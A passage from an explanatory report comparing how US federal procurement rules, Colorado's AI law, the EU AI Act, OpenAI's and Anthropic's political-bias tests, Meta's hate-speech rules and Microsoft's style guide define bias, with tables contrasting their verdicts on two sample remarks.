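The wording has kept changing as agencies turn the principles into contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, published a first draft of a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), this draft still gave DEI as an example of a dogma, and the June draft dropped the example. Contractors still objected. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments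 show*, reports that companies found the definition of the principles vague, and that a coalition of contractors said its members could not generally guarantee a model's neutrality.

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). Will (2026) found in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors now have the easier task of making "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. But the government may still test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, so contractors can't know in advance exactly what it will test. It may also suspend the model at any time.

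Other agencies have kept closer to the original wording. The Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) told its purchasing staff in May to include both principles in new orders for language models. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon reminded its staff on 20 October that compliance is mandatory and gave them contract language they could adapt. A company could therefore sell the same model to two agencies under different terms.

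The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Agency staff can report an output they consider slanted. A supplier has a reasonable period to fix a problem before an agency ends the contract and charges the supplier for removing the model. A member of the public who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot has no comparable right under the order.

### Colorado's law on unequal outcomes

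A dispute over a Colorado law was also about which standard is neutral, although it concerned decisions rather than wording. The law required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in services such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case later that month.

The government objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional "disparate impact", which occurs when a rule affects groups unequally even though it mentions none of them. Suppose a lender's program applies the same criteria to everyone and approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. Someone who judges the program by its outcomes will want the lender to investigate the gap, while someone who judges it by whether everyone faces the same rule may see nothing to correct and may regard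 an adjustment by race as discrimination. The government took the second view and argued that the law "compels discrimination", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

It also objected to an exemption for programs that increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". Under the exemption, a program that favoured a group could be lawful or unlawful depending on that group's history. A Justice Department official called such laws a way to "infect" products with "woke DEI ideology".

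Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act on 14 May, and companies must comply with the new version from 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). A federal proposal in July still singled out the old law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not define bias. Article 10 covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers must examine their data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article also sets a statistical requirement, that the data be "sufficiently representative".

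The standard is therefore mostly existing law. EU discrimination law protects men as well as women, but it permits some measures that favour an under-represented sex. The Act's introductory text also states that biased data can perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination, particularly against vulnerable groups. This is close to the idea of reinforcing unfair power, but the introductory text guides interpretation without imposing duties.

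Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, a broader right than the American order provides. But Article 10 would not help a visitor who objected to an archive's description of "Picasso and his mistress", because a catalogue is not a high-risk AI system.

The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them and letting more developers process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to look for bias. A developer who doesn't know which applicants belong to a minority can't easily check whether a program treats those applicants worse.

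### Developers' tests for political bias

AI companies have written more detailed definitions of political bias than governments have. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The prompts for each topic ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

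- dismissing the user's point of view
- amplifying the user's political anger or enthusiasm
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user had not asked for that
- refusing to discuss a political topic without a good reason.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts affected the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure could be low even for a biased model, because most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and spreadsheets, where political bias can rarely appear.

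Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, from November 2025, compares answers to pairs of prompts, such as a request for an essay in favour of a policy and a request for an essay against it. A model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model under test refused to help. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may score differently.

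Both tests mostly measure whether a model treats a conservative and a liberal alike. But a model can treat both sides alike and still be wrong. If the evidence strongly supports one side, an honest model may write a weaker essay for the other, and a test based on pairs can't easily distinguish this from favouritism.

The tests also cover only political bias, so companies that report little of it have not shown that their models treat social groups fairly. A model could be even-handed about immigration policy and still rate speakers of African-American English as less intelligent, as most of the models in Törnberg's experiment did.

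### Meta's rules and Microsoft's advice

Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram forbid attacking people for characteristics such as race, sex, religion, caste and disability. The general rule is symmetric, so attacking men for their sex breaks it just as attacking women for theirs does.

Symmetric rules have had some strange results. In 2017, ProPublica reported that Facebook trained moderators to protect "white men" but not "Black children". Race and sex were protected characteristics but age was not, and a group defined partly by an unprotected characteristic lost its protection. The rule would have this effect even if nobody at Facebook preferred white men.

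In December 2020, the *Washington Post* reported that Facebook was changing its automated systems to prioritize the most harmful attacks, such as slurs against Black people, Muslims and Jews. Contemptuous remarks about white people, men and Americans became a low priority. They still broke the written rules and users could report them, but the software no longer deleted them automatically. Facebook in effect kept a rule that protected all these groups equally but enforced it unequally, on the grounds that some attacks do more harm than others.

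In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules to allow claims that people are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. It did not make the same exception for race or religion. The exception is worded to apply equally to claims about gay and straight people, but gay and transgender people lose most of the protection because far more people call them mentally ill. Users can appeal to Meta, and then to its Oversight Board, which hears only a small share of cases.

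Microsoft's public style guide has a page on "bias-free communication". It gives advice and lists of replacements, such as "chair" for "chairman" and "workforce" for "manpower", but no general definition of bias. It tells writers not to use gendered pronouns for people in general and to avoid generalisations about people and cultures, even positive ones. The advice is easier to follow than the power-based definition because a writer only has to notice the generalisation in "Asians are naturally good at maths", not work out who has power. But it doesn't help with "Picasso and his mistress", which describes one woman rather than a group.

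### Comparing the standards

The power-based definition is in the last row for comparison.

| Source of the definition | Standard | Symmetric? | Who can contest a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Accuracy and ideological neutrality | In general terms, but DEI is the only dogma it names | Agency staff can report outputs, and suppliers get time to fix them |
| GSA contract clause | Accuracy and objectivity, with government tests for bias and ideological content | Yes, on paper | Contractors, through their contracts |
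| EU AI Act | Safety, fundamental rights and discrimination law | Mostly, with exceptions for measures that help some groups | Anyone, by complaining to a national authority |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Equal treatment of political views | Mostly | Users can send feedback, but have no formal appeal |
| Meta | No attacks based on protected characteristics | Mostly on paper, less so in enforcement | Users, through Meta and then the Oversight Board |
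| Microsoft's style guide | Inclusive wording without generalisations | Mostly | Writers outside Microsoft can ignore it |
| Havens and colleagues | Equitable power relations | No | People whom the researchers consult |

The next table illustrates the differences with two remarks a chatbot might write. The first is "White men get promoted because of systemic racism, not talent." The second is a similar remark about a minoritised group, "Black women get promoted because of diversity targets, not talent."

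| Definition | Remark about white men | Remark about Black women |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Probably a breach, if the developer built in the judgment | Probably a breach too, though the order's examples don't mention this view |
| EU AI Act | Relevant only if it is in the data for a high-risk system | The same |
| OpenAI's test | Biased, if the chatbot presents it as its own opinion | The same |
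| Anthropic's test | Depends on how well the chatbot argues the other side | The same |
| Meta's rules | A possible attack, if moderators read it as an insult to the men's ability | The same on paper, but a higher priority under the 2020 changes |
| Microsoft's style guide | A generalisation to avoid | The same |
| Havens and colleagues | Not biased in a company where white men hold most senior posts | Biased, because it helps to justify keeping Black women out of those posts |

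If a user asked for a speech containing either remark, the order's exception would probably apply. If the user asked why people get promoted at a particular company, both remarks would probably fail the truth-seeking principle, because each gives one sweeping cause and dismisses talent without evidence. Accuracy matters more than neutrality in this example. The power-based definition is the only one that clearly gives the two remarks opposite verdicts, for the reasons given in the discussion of insults to dominant groups.

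### Does either approach avoid politics?

Critics of the power-based definition can argue that nobody can apply it without taking a political position. An annotator has to decide which groups are dominant and which inequalities are unfair, and these are among the main things political parties disagree about.

This objection is stronger for a government than for an archive. A tax office serves people of every party, and they can't choose another one, so it has good reason to want a chatbot that answers tax questions without volunteering a view on whether the taxpayer is privileged. If a government adopted the power-based definition, the next government could also keep the definition but change which groups count as dominant.

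But a neutral standard needs a midpoint, and somebody has to choose it. OpenAI and Anthropic both concentrated on American politics, and a position on healthcare that is moderate in the United States may be well outside the mainstream in Sweden. The midpoint also moves over time. A neutral chatbot in 1900 would have given equal support to both sides of the debate over women's suffrage, and few people would now call that unbiased.

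Another problem with the executive order is that some of the concepts it lists under DEI are partly about facts. Suppose an agency employee asks why Black applicants get fewer job interviews. Research on discrimination and other explanations are both relevant to a truthful answer. A developer who trained a model to avoid the subject for fear of losing a contract would satisfy one reading of the neutrality principle but undermine truth-seeking. A Brookings commentary raises a similar question about what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice, since it surely can't require algorithms to favour discrimination.

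Supporters of the order could answer that it forbids manipulating answers but doesn't forbid mentioning research. That is probably the fairest reading, and the budget office's decision to drop "such as DEI" makes it easier to defend. But the order describes merely incorporating these concepts as part of DEI, so a cautious developer might not rely on that reading.

Neutrality between political parties is still a workable goal for a chatbot that answers the public's questions, provided that accuracy comes first. It is much less useful for an archive's catalogue. No party has a position on how to describe the woman in the Picasso portrait, so nonpartisanship gives an archivist no reason to change or keep the description.
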